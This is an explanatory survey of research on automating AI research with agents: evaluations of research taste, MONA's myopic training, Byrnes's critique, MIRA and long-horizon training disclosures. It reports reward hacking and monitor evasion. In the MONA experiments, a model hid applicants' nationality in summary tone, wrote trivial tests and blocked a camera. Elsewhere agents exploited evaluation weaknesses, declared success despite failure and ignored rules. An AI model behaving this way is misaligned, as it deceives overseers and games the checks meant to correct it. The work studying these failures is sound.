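(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 16%

The idea is almost as promising as it was before the test. A negative result from a larger test, one that detects a right idea 90% of the time, would have lowered the chance that the idea is right to about 3%, and then it would make sense to investigate something else.

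Another instance of the model reviewed the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It found many of the faults that the human authors later found, such as hand-picked examples, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

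The AI reviews look promising as a check on research quality, but two bad papers can't show whether the reviews recognise quality or would reject any paper.

Two papers are also a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had no option to stop and report failure, which may have contributed to the alarm agent's negative result. The researchers disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

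Even so, they got much the same outcome when they repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. That agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test its best one properly.

Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed twelve collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents avoided this and were better engineers than the collaborators had predicted, but the agents' papers still failed.

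### Ideas or execution

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, tested agents on problems that do have a score. They took five papers that major conferences had highlighted in 2025 and removed each paper's new method, but kept the data, the scoring code and the older methods it had beaten. An agent then had to invent a method that beat the older ones. An agent using GPT-5 made three attempts at each problem, with 12 hours and $10 per attempt.

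It succeeded in 1 of 15 attempts. On average, it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which involved testing a method on different data or in different settings.

The one success was a method for explaining predictions about time series, which are measurements taken over time. It did about 7% better than the published solution on average over two measures, but it was 27% better on one and 13% worse on the other, where it also did worse than the older method. That is a good result for 12 hours of work, though not a clear win over the published solution.

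Garikaparthi and colleagues tested whether poor ideas were to blame by telling the agent the main idea behind each published method, without the code. The agent still fell short of the older methods. In one case, the idea was to train a second model to generate practice data. The agent's plan described this correctly, but its generator never produced any data. The researchers conclude that execution limited the agent more than ideas did.

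This seems to contradict the shadow evaluations, where the agents could carry out almost anything but failed on judgement. However, those agents used a newer model and had 300 times the budget for model use. Plausibly, agents have become good enough at engineering that weak judgement now limits them, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

ResearchGym also has many examples of weak judgement. One problem was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones. Across more than 20 runs, the agents proposed the same basic recipe under different names. Another problem was to split scientific text into units. The published solution involved collecting thousands of documents to build a new dataset, but the agents always wrote text-matching rules. Resuming the best run on each problem with another 12 hours and $10 didn't help.

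Some of these failures would be easy to check for. One agent repeatedly checked a log file that had stopped changing eight hours earlier. It noticed that the timestamp was stuck but decided that the output was probably delayed, and kept waiting even though the training run had crashed. A simple program could have compared the timestamp with the current time and raised an alarm.

Trehan and Chopra sorted the problems in their four attempts to produce a paper into six failure modes:

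- using popular software and data formats from the model's training instead of the ones in the instructions
- replacing a difficult plan with a simpler one during the work
- losing track of earlier decisions, as their growing project files showed
- declaring success despite obvious failure
- lacking the practical knowledge that experts in a field rarely write down
- designing experiments that couldn't answer the question

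In one case, a training run timed out and the coding agent replaced the planned search method with a simple standard one, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. In another, the system tested a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below the published level, which made any comparison meaningless. A checker could catch both errors by comparing the code with the plan and requiring a working baseline before anything else runs. It is harder to decide whether the hypothesis was worth testing.

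The system had an agent meant to revise failing ideas, but people ended most of the failed experiments. Trehan and Chopra observed a few runs with 2025 models and didn't measure how common each failure was.

Li and colleagues, who also measured how much agents gain from their own notes, tried to separate choosing a direction from carrying it out. They recorded 756 runs by seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks and calculated three scores by fixed rules:

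- Solution framing depends on the best result so far in the early, middle and late parts of a run, so an agent does well if it finds a strong direction soon.
- Execution depends on whether each new version runs and gives correct output, with a deduction for failed builds.
- Feedback control depends on how much of its best score the agent keeps at the end, and how well it recovers after a change makes things worse.

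The models scored from 0.88 to 0.97 on execution. The ranges were wider for framing (0.47 to 0.61) and feedback control (0.77 to 0.93), which suggests that models differ more in choosing directions and using results than in producing code that works. The three scales measure different things, so a 0.6 for framing isn't necessarily worse than a 0.9 for execution.

Scores also varied by type of task. GPU programming, which includes the kernel work that suits short jobs well, had the lowest framing score, at 0.37. Model development tasks had the highest execution score (0.99) but the lowest feedback control score (0.74). In those tasks, agents could easily produce a new version that ran, but had trouble keeping their improvements.

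These rules score an idea only by its results. A good idea implemented badly gets a low framing score, and an agent that never has a setback can get a high score for feedback control without showing that it can recover from one. Every task also came with a goal and a scoring method, so the experiment didn't test whether agents can choose a problem.

Li and colleagues also looked for new ideas in the best solution from each model on each task, 252 in all. They counted three as novel, while 111 combined several established techniques and 16 exploited a weakness in the evaluation. When agents departed from standard methods, then, they cheated more often than they invented something. A model did the first sorting and people checked only the solutions it had labelled novel, so they may have missed other novel ones.

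Poor choice of ideas also limited the agents in Ryan Greenblatt's AI research task. On other small research projects, he could often compensate by having the agents work much more thoroughly, which meant doing a lot of low-value work. This is practical when experiments take few resources.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic has some evidence that models are getting better at choosing what to do next. It examined 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour that led the session off course for a while.

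Anthropic showed different Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

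Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone astray, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A model could win many of these comparisons by suggesting almost any sensible alternative. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

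The two results give a rough idea of how often researchers would have to go astray before it made sense to replace their choices with the model's. If a share w of all decisions resembled the 129 detours and the rest resembled the strong moves, the model's suggestions would be better more than half the time only if

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) > 0.5

This requires w to be above 68%. The estimate is crude because the 20% figure isn't specific to Mythos Preview and many real decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clearly strong. But very few good researchers can be wrong that often. The model may be more useful as a second opinion, although a researcher who asks for one doesn't have the judge's hindsight and must still decide whether to take the advice.

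The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, because all the models were tested on the same 129 moments. Each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the 13-point rise is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

The judge's verdicts are also uncertain. The researcher's detour was known to have failed, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the judge had to predict how it would have gone. The judge may also have favoured suggestions that resembled the researcher's eventual solution, even if another route would have been quicker. The second set of moments shows that the judge doesn't automatically favour whatever Claude writes, though it could still have a smaller bias.

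Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge rated these sessions too. In those sessions and in the next-step test, a person had already chosen the problem, and the work was usually much shorter than the work behind a research paper.

### How much taste progress needs

Anthropic gives two replies to the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research. One is that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work. If people choose the directions and Claude does nearly everything else, each person can direct far more research than before, even if Claude never develops good research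 taste.

The other reply is that taste may be an ordinary skill that models lack at first and later acquire. Anthropic compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, which earlier models did badly.

The argument about incremental progress is strongest when experiments take little computing time. If a share p of ideas works and each test takes time C, finding one that works takes C/p on average. About one in 35 of the five-minute experiments by Andrej Karpathy's agent was useful, so each useful change took about three hours of computing. At that speed, poor taste in choosing experiments hardly matters. If each test took a week on a large cluster, the same success rate would mean eight months of computing per useful change, and doubling the rate would save four months.

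Incremental research at a large company includes many expensive tests, so someone still has to choose which small ideas to pursue. Anthropic says its staff, working with AI, now produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Choosing well is more valuable when ideas and code are easy to produce.

Greenblatt is less optimistic about taste, which he thinks is improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to carry out tasks. He thinks this is because taste comes mainly from pretraining (the initial training on a huge amount of text) or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't transfer well between fields. He estimates that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, though he thought it might speed up in 2026.

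This is an informed impression from trying to automate research. Anthropic did measure a 13-point gain in five months, but only in a narrow kind of judgement, and that gain can't be compared directly with the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. Models' research taste could be improving at an encouraging rate and still be falling further behind their engineering. Anthropic also admits that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher.

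### Teaching taste through short judgements

Developers could adapt Anthropic's next-step test to train research taste without long episodes. They could show a model the record of a finished project up to some decision, ask for the next step, and have a judge score the answer using the rest of the record. The project may have taken people months, but the model gets its reward within seconds. It also can't influence a project that has already ended, so this training doesn't reward schemes that would take months to work. The model could still learn to write suggestions that impress the judge without being good.

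Predictions avoid that problem because they can be scored without a judge. The model reads about a past experiment and gives a probability p that the change helped. The result y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, and the penalty is (p − y)². A model that believes the chance is 30% gets the lowest expected penalty by answering 30%, so it gains nothing from exaggerating. A company with thousands of logged experiments could train a model this way to recognise which changes tend to work.

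The logs matter because published papers leave out most failures. Trehan and Chopra cite two mathematicians who say that people in their field seldom write down why an obvious approach doesn't work. A model trained on papers therefore learns little about when to abandon an approach. Trehan and Chopra expect that developers will divide research into separate skills, each with its own grading rules, and train small specialised models on them, though they haven't tested this.

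When a model is trained on past decisions, the records contain results only for the experiments that people chose to run, and adding more logs won't fix this. If the model suggests something very different, the judge has to guess how it would turn out. For small experiments, the developer could run the suggestion to find out.

A project can also fail even though every step looks right. The alarm agent's caveats made its paper more accurate, and a judge that saw only one revision at a time might have approved them all, but the paper still scored 1 out of 6. Somebody has to check periodically whether the project is worth continuing. That can also be a short job, done by a new instance that reads the record and has no attachment to the earlier work.

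Li and colleagues have some evidence that such a reminder helps. They used a model to improve the rules and software around an agent. One of the new rules made the agent stop after every five saved versions, consider whether progress had stalled, and try a larger change if it had. On one task, the agent then switched from Python to C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The full set of changes raised the average score by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop them and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind. There was no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

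A written instruction to pause may not be enough, because the agents in the shadow evaluations acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. A separate program should enforce the pause.

Completing whole projects could teach a model which plans suit its own abilities, something short judgements miss. An excellent plan for an expert may be a bad one for an agent that can't carry it out. But whole projects are a slow way to learn this. At ResearchGym's success rate, a developer would need up to 180 hours of running time for each attempt that beat the older methods, and the reward wouldn't show which of the agent's many decisions had been good. Garikaparthi and colleagues say that only leading models can make any progress on these problems, which ruled out running their own training experiments.

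None of these studies compared the two approaches directly, by training one copy of a model on short judgements and another on complete projects, then giving both a question from an unpublished paper. It is therefore unclear how well a model can learn to run a project from isolated decisions.

Long projects wouldn't solve the problem of choosing what to study either. The value of a research question may become clear only years after the project ends, so even a six-month episode would need a substitute measure, such as a reviewer's opinion of the finished paper. A developer could ask the same reviewer to judge the proposal on the first day. That judgment would be less reliable without the results, but the model wouldn't have had six months to learn how to persuade the reviewer.

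## Training the parts without rewarding the final result

Developers who divide research into jobs still have to choose what to train the models on. In the project to make a small language model train faster, job 3 was to find which operations take the most time. A developer could train a model for this job in four ways:

| Method | What the model learns from | Feedback horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Records of people or other models doing the job well | None, because there is no reward |
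| Reward per job | A checker's score for the accuracy of the measurements | One job |
| Approval | An overseer's opinion of how much this step will help the project | One step |
| Reward for the whole project | The training time that the project finally reaches | The whole project |

Whether imitation is the safest method depends on who picks the records and how. If developers keep only the logs of projects that ended well and train the model to copy every step, they reinforce each step because the project succeeded, perhaps months later. This is outcome-based training with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model may also pick up habits from the people or models that produced the logs, including models that learned from long projects.

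Rewarding each job separately lets the model improve on its examples, but some jobs are useful only because of what comes later. For example, an accurate list of slow operations is worthless if nobody can speed them up. Rewarding the model based on the final training time would account for this, but that would be long-horizon training. With approval, an overseer instead judges each step by how useful they expect it to be, before anyone knows how it turned out.

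### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval into a precise training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step t to maximise the expected value of

r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t) r_T

MONA drops every term after the first and adds the overseer's approval, A_t:

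r_t + A_t

A_t is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can look as far ahead as they like, but the model gets no credit for anything that happens after the step. If the model prepares a trick at step 3 that succeeds at step 9, the success doesn't reinforce the preparation. Step 3 is reinforced only if the overseer approves of it at the time.

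MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. It doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step or from misleading the overseer about the step it is proposing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

The paper also describes an intermediate version that counts the rewards of the next M steps and then adds approval for what follows. A research programme could use this to train normally within a job and rely on approval at its end. In the paper's simplest test, a larger M tended to improve performance but also led to reward hacking more often.

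### What ordinary training learned in three tests

In the first test, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It got one reward for tests that were valid and correct, and another for the share of those tests that its program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests that almost any program could pass, such as a set that all had the same answer. With MONA, the model got a lower reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.

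The second test used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In this data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to covertly convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary praised her low debt relative to income. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary warned that she had very little money to spare. The monitor almost never flagged this behavior. The model trained with MONA didn't convey nationality this way, and its decisions were about as accurate as possible without that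 information.

The monitor probably didn't teach the model to hide the information. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone.

The third test was a simple grid in which an agent had to push a block into a hole. The agent got 1 point per block and lost 0.01 per move, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and then got both blocks into the hole. The second point offset the penalty for up to 100 extra moves. An agent trained with MONA didn't block the camera.

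In the two language-model tests, both methods gave the model the same reward at each step. They differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier action. Feedback on every step is therefore not enough to prevent multi-step cheating, because ordinary training also provided it.

### What MONA costs

MONA kept the model from earning unwanted reward in these tests, but it could also keep a model from earning reward that researchers want. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later thought was brilliant. An overseer who shared their first opinion would have discouraged the move. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model trained with MONA would rarely, if ever, learn moves like this. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, when they thought people could still detect and correct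 most reward hacking.

The experiments give little evidence about how much worse AI systems would do AI research if they weren't rewarded for the final result. Each episode in the language-model experiments had only two steps, and the overseer could judge the first without much context. The overseer's approval didn't have to be perfect, since in the programming experiment it ignored whether the tests covered the problem well. But in the grid experiment, an agent trained with very poor approval failed to complete the task unless it could also plan several moves ahead.

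Developers might try to improve approval by looking at what happens after each step. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan test by having a frozen copy of a model make the decision from each summary and basing approval on the result. The summaries again contained the hidden nationality, because the model learned to influence the frozen copy. Approval protects against this only if it depends on how good a step looks before its results are known.

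Scoring a model's suggestions against the record of a finished project avoids this problem, because the record can't change in response.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that this kind of approval solves the narrow problem it addresses, but doubts that a system trained this way could do much research. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, which he first wrote before the method was called MONA, he asks the reader to imagine working on a project without caring whether it succeeds, only how the next step would look to a boss who might audit it.

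The auditor hasn't been doing the work and doesn't know most of what the worker has figured out. Suppose the project is to design an aeroplane and the worker proposes asking a bolt supplier how it tempers its steel. This may be the right question, but the auditor would need to know a lot about the design to see why. Since the worker has no interest in progress, the auditor has to pick out the one useful proposal from thousands that look similar, not just recognise a reasonable one. Byrnes thinks the auditor would end up redoing much of the project. He expects the problem to be especially bad for steps meant to find something out.

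The usual reply is that the overseer can have help. Farquhar and colleagues point out that judging a plan is easier than making one, and suggest that an overseer could ask the model for an explanation or commission a team to study the proposal. Byrnes agrees that thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce the loss, but doesn't agree that they would eliminate it.

Dividing the work into jobs also weakens Byrnes's objection. His worker holds months of context internally, whereas a new instance has only its training and the project's files. An auditor can read the same files. For a kernel, the auditor may need only the specification and the test results.

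Choosing the next experiment requires much more reading. If training needs 10,000 judged decisions and an expert takes an hour to judge each one, the work would take one person about five years. A company could train a second model to predict the experts' judgments, but the research model might then learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

Some kinds of help for the overseer would also bring the original problem back. In the loan test, an overseer might use a prediction market to estimate how much reward a summary will lead to. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the prediction was high.

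Byrnes assumes that very capable AI will depend mainly on reinforcement learning and says that readers with other assumptions may reach other conclusions. For the systems of the time, he thought that not rewarding the final result might leave performance unchanged or even improve it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared ways of training a model to choose the best of 500 solutions to a maths problem, and feedback on each step worked better than feedback on the final answer. But a step in a proof is right or wrong whatever comes next, while an experiment may be valuable only because of what someone does with the result.

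### Partial credit for subtasks

Developers who can't afford expert approval may use automatic checkpoints instead. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used them to train agents on simulated household chores, text-based science tasks and tasks that involve several apps. One model, the proposer, explores the environment, makes up a task and carries it out, saving the state of the environment after each subtask. A second model, the solver, then attempts the task without seeing the saved states. The solver's reward is 1 if it finishes the task, and otherwise the fraction of the saved states that it reached.

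Rewarding completed subtasks helps because the training method compares several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences in reward. If the solver succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail. If only success is rewarded, the solver learns nothing from those eight attempts. But if subtasks also earn reward, and half of failed attempts complete one subtask while the other half complete none, the chance that eight failures all get the same score is less than 1%.

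On the app tasks, a model with 30 billion parameters succeeded 60% of the time after this training, compared with 46% after training without subtasks and 63% after training on tasks written by people. The training without subtasks also used different tasks, so partial credit may explain only some of the gain. None of the tasks was AI research.

The subtasks make the reward more informative, but the solver still gets one score for the whole attempt, so an early action can get credit for a subtask completed near the end. A subtask still counts if the solver later undoes it, so a failed attempt can score well and leave nothing useful behind. To reward actions sooner, developers would have to end the episode at each checkpoint and start another from the saved state.

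### Long-horizon training for the manager alone

*Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a research system developed at Meta that comes close to the original proposal for bounded jobs. A manager reads selected evidence from the project's files and writes a work order with an objective, an approach and a way to tell whether it worked. A new executor carries out the work order, saves the results and leaves a note. Both start the next round with an empty context window.

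This arrangement helped before any training. On 30 difficult maths proofs, GPT-5.5 averaged 67% when it answered directly and 100% in MIRA. Most of the gap closed when the researchers made GPT-5.5 keep working until it had written as much as MIRA, so MIRA may have helped mainly by keeping the model working longer. In a matched pair of 48-hour runs with GPT-6 Astra, MIRA improved the design of a language model more than OpenAI's Codex agent did, reaching a final loss of 3.05 compared with Codex's 3.23.

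Samanta and colleagues then trained a manager based on a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. The reward after each decision was any improvement in the project's best score on a quick test. Each decision also got credit for all later improvements, without discounting (γ = 1), so its total credit was the final best score minus the best score before the decision. MIRA trains the manager on this total, which JANUS only forecasts.

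A project could have up to 20 decisions. The training method mixes actual results with a forecast of them, but the actual results have at least 95% of the weight even at the first decision. Emptying the context window doesn't interrupt the credit, because Samanta and colleagues join the separate pieces of a project before calculating it. The credit stops only at the real end of the project.

In MIRA, the executors got no training. The manager's decisions made up about 26% of the text the two roles wrote, so nearly three-quarters of the text had no long-horizon reward. But the manager's feedback horizon was the entire project, so decomposition concentrated long-horizon training in one component instead of removing it.

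The training had mixed results. A manager trained on three kinds of task solved 63 of 100 problems about finding a formula to fit data, up from 50 without training. It also solved 84 of 100 problems about networks of cause and effect, up from 76, though its practice on such problems covered only forecasting progress, not choosing what to do. But a manager trained directly on the network problems solved only 48. The researchers trained one manager per set-up, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

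Training also seems to have improved the manager's research taste. A judge model compared 400 projects run by the trained manager with 400 run by the untrained one. It found that 28% of the trained manager's projects included an experiment that distinguished between rival ideas, up from 17% before training. The share that kept trying small variations on an unproductive idea fell from 34% to 19%. Agents in the shadow evaluations had similar weaknesses. However, all the trained versions in the comparison got credit for later results, so it isn't clear how much worse a manager would do if it got credit only for the next investigation.

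Ajeya Cotra's worry about long projects applies to the manager, which could learn strategies that produce benefits only after many investigations. The manager also has more influence than any executor because it decides what they all work on. But auditors can read its work orders and concentrate on one component. In MIRA, the training changed only a small add-on to the model, and the executors ran without it. Developers would lose this separation if they later trained the executors on the manager's logs.

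A developer could instead try MONA on the manager, by rewarding each work order for the immediate improvement it produces and for an overseer's approval. MIRA's forecasts couldn't replace the overseer, because the forecasting model was trained on project outcomes.

### Whether final results are harder to learn from

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the disadvantage of giving a long series of steps only a single score at the end is smaller than it looks, at least when learning from recorded attempts. This weakens a common argument for process-based supervision, which is that a final score contains too little information about the steps.

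Suppose there are n recorded attempts, each with H steps. With process supervision, the data includes a reward for every step. With outcome supervision, it includes only the total, R. The developer can still estimate the individual rewards by choosing the reward function whose sums best fit the totals. If the developer then uses this function to predict how well a new policy (a way of choosing actions) will do, the error is at most about

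H^(3/2) × √(C log(N/δ) / n)

Here N is the number of reward functions considered, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and the formula omits a constant factor. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the recorded attempts did.

Surprisingly, C concerns single steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 actions, it is about a million times as likely to produce the complete sequence. The proof shows that data covering the individual steps is enough to learn from totals, though researchers had worried that data on complete sequences would be needed.

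A reward function could fit the totals and still be wrong about the steps, with one estimate too high and another too low. But if many attempts reach the same situation through different steps and then continue differently, such errors can't cancel in all of them, so some of the totals won't fit.

The difference the theorem allows grows as a power of H, so it can be large. The formula requires eight times as many attempts to guarantee the same error when each attempt is twice as long. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on a different learning problem, estimates that feedback on each step reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

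The coverage assumption may also fail for research agents. If the model's situation includes everything written so far, two attempts are hardly ever in the same situation, so covering each step again amounts to covering complete sequences. The result also may not hold when a model gathers new attempts as it learns. For that case, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an efficient method that uses only total rewards, but proves that the gap between total and per-step rewards can be exponential.

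The theorem doesn't address the safety argument. It assumes that the recorded total is the true sum of what the developer wants, which excludes cases where a model tampers with a test or misleads a reviewer. It is also about how many examples a developer needs to learn a reward, not how far back a reward can reinforce an action, which is the subject of MONA.

Developers often score a step by how much it raises the expected final result. Jia and colleagues also prove that training on the sum of these scores has the same best policy as training on the final result itself. A company can therefore truthfully say that it rewards every step and still create all the incentives of outcome-based training, so an auditor has to ask where the step scores came from.

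### What short rewards don't fix

Even if every reward arrives within minutes, a model may already have a hidden goal from pretraining or other training. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive to cheat but doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model might have developed a character that leads it to cheat even without a reward.

Byrnes thinks approval could even strengthen long-term goals. Auditors care about the future, so a model has to think about the future to predict what they will like. Training reinforces a long-term goal as long as the goal leads to steps that auditors like. By the time it leads to steps they dislike, it may be too late to correct the model.

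Byrnes worries more about this when a single step includes a lot of private reasoning, as an hour-long research job might. He would rather change a model's motives directly, using methods for looking inside it, and doesn't think approval makes that easier.

Jobs that are each acceptable can also combine badly. Suppose one job loosens the tolerance in a kernel test because a new number format rounds more coarsely. Another job then selects the fastest kernel that passes, for a calculation that still uses the old format. Both jobs met their specifications, but the company now has an inaccurate kernel. MONA removes the incentive to plan such a combination, but it can't prevent an accidental one.

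Small declines in performance can add up in the same way. If a checker accepts any change that raises a model's loss by less than 0.5%, ten accepted changes can raise it by about 5%. Checking every pair of jobs for bad interactions soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 jobs make almost 500,000 pairs, and some problems appear only when three or more jobs are combined.

Somebody therefore has to test the combined result against the project's original aim. Developers can use this test to reject the result, or to correct a checker or a job description. If they also use it to choose which projects' logs to train on, they are again rewarding every step for the project's final result.

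## Why developers train on long tasks

Some AI companies train models for tasks that take hours or days, even though short jobs are easier to check and give more frequent rewards. Their announcements usually describe how long a finished model can work, which doesn't reveal how long its training episodes were or when it received rewards.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

In May 2025, OpenAI said it had trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex programming agent, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. That November, it introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI had seen it work on one task for more than 24 hours.

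OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later internal model that the company trained for long-running tasks. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it also found a better way to lower the learning rate during training. Six later record-setting entries cited its submission, so other people found its AI research useful.

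OpenAI says its models were worse at remembering instructions during long attempts, and that training them to remember helped. The company doesn't disclose how long those attempts were or how it calculated the reward.

In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that most of its training and evaluation settings are meant to isolate agents from each other. But in some samples, a model can delegate work to other agents. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* covers guidelines in which OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders.

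| Question | What OpenAI has stated | What outsiders can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| How long are the episodes? | It trained a model for long-running tasks, and such models may act for hours, days or weeks | Some training episodes probably last many hours |
| Does training continue across summaries? | It trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows | A reward at the end may also reinforce actions from before a summary |
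| What are the environments? | They include real coding tasks, and some samples allow delegation | Some models may already practise directing other agents |
| What earns the reward? | Automated graders play a part | Some scores probably depend on the finished result |

Rohin Shah, one of Drexler's early critics, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that reinforcement learning episodes lasted roughly a week at most, not a year. He therefore expected models to learn to grab short-term rewards, and thought they were less likely to develop ambitious long-range goals. But a week is still long enough for a model to prepare something on Monday that earns a reward on Friday.

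### Training a model to reproduce papers

Academic papers describe this kind of training more fully. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning research. The model reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments without access to the official code. A judge model then grades its code against a detailed list of requirements. For the final test, they used PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers whose authors wrote the requirements.

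The model first learned by imitating thousands of long attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many were too long for its context window, so Liu and colleagues cut them into overlapping pieces and put the paper at the start of each piece. They then used reinforcement learning and limited each attempt to two hours, then four, and finally six. They considered reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible because a single attempt can take more than 12 hours.

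| Training completed | Average PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| Basic training as an agent | 38.6 |
| Imitation of long attempts | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation accounted for 72% of the total gain. However, Liu and colleagues filtered the attempts partly by the judge's score, so imitation also favoured whatever led to good final results. Reinforcement learning added another 6.7 points, most of them with the six-hour limit. The later stages also gave the model more training, so the longer limit may not explain the whole difference.

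The reinforcement learning did little for other kinds of work. The final model fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, while the earlier version, trained only by imitation, fixed 304. It completed 8 of 48 difficult terminal tasks, up from 7, and succeeded 23 times out of 300 on security tasks, up from 15. Any of these differences could be due to chance. In 22 machine-learning competitions, it beat the median human entry six times, compared with five for the earlier version. Liu and colleagues present these results as evidence of general improvement, but the results fit at least as well with the model having learned a mostly specialised skill.

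The published method doesn't make the feedback horizon completely clear. The formula gives each piece of an attempt its own score, but in the description of the computing system, the judge starts work when the time limit expires. This suggests that all the pieces shared the final result. If they did, the feedback horizon was almost six hours, even for actions in the first piece.

### Twelve hours of research after imitation alone

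Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, trained a model for long tasks without reinforcement learning. They had AI agents build 1,535 practice tasks from professional problems. A separate agent tried each task to make sure the materials didn't already contain part of the solution. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate 2,852 attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

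To see whether this helped with research, they gave the original and trained models four problems, with up to 12 hours for each. Hidden tests scored the final submissions from 0 to 100:

| Problem | Original model | Trained model | Hours the original model worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning routes for a warehouse robot | 14.6 | 39.7 | 11.4 |
| Estimating friction on the seabed from tides | 27.4 | 48.2 | 1.1 |
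| Playing the number game 2048 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 1.3 |
| Combining 3D scans from several angles | 21.9 | 49.0 | 0.2 |

The trained model used all 12 hours each time and gained between 7.7 and 27 points. Each model had only one run per problem. If the training had made no difference, the trained model would still have won all four comparisons about 6% of the time. The result is promising, but four runs are too few to estimate the gain reliably.

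Some of the original model's failures looked easy to prevent. It stopped work on the 3D scans after 12 minutes because it had done well on its own test, which ignored surfaces visible only from other angles. On the robot problem, it found a solution that needed an average of 286 button presses, almost as good as the trained model's 281, but then submitted a version that needed 466.

A small program outside the model could have saved the best version and started a new episode whenever the model stopped early. Zou and colleagues didn't test this, so their comparison may overstate how much training would add to a well-organised set of short jobs.

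The practice attempts averaged only 53 turns, yet the trained model continued to make progress over 12 hours. This supports Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that skill may transfer from smaller tasks to larger ones. Zou and colleagues kept 93% of the attempts they collected, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro had succeeded on only half of a sample of 100 tasks, so the training data must have included many failures. Unlike the imitation stage in *KLong*, this training mostly taught the model to copy a way of working, whether or not it had led to success.

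### The cost of long episodes

If each round of attempts in reinforcement learning takes six hours, 100 rounds take 25 days. With ten-minute jobs, the same 100 rounds take about 17 hours. Extra computers allow more attempts per round, but they don't make a six-hour attempt finish sooner.

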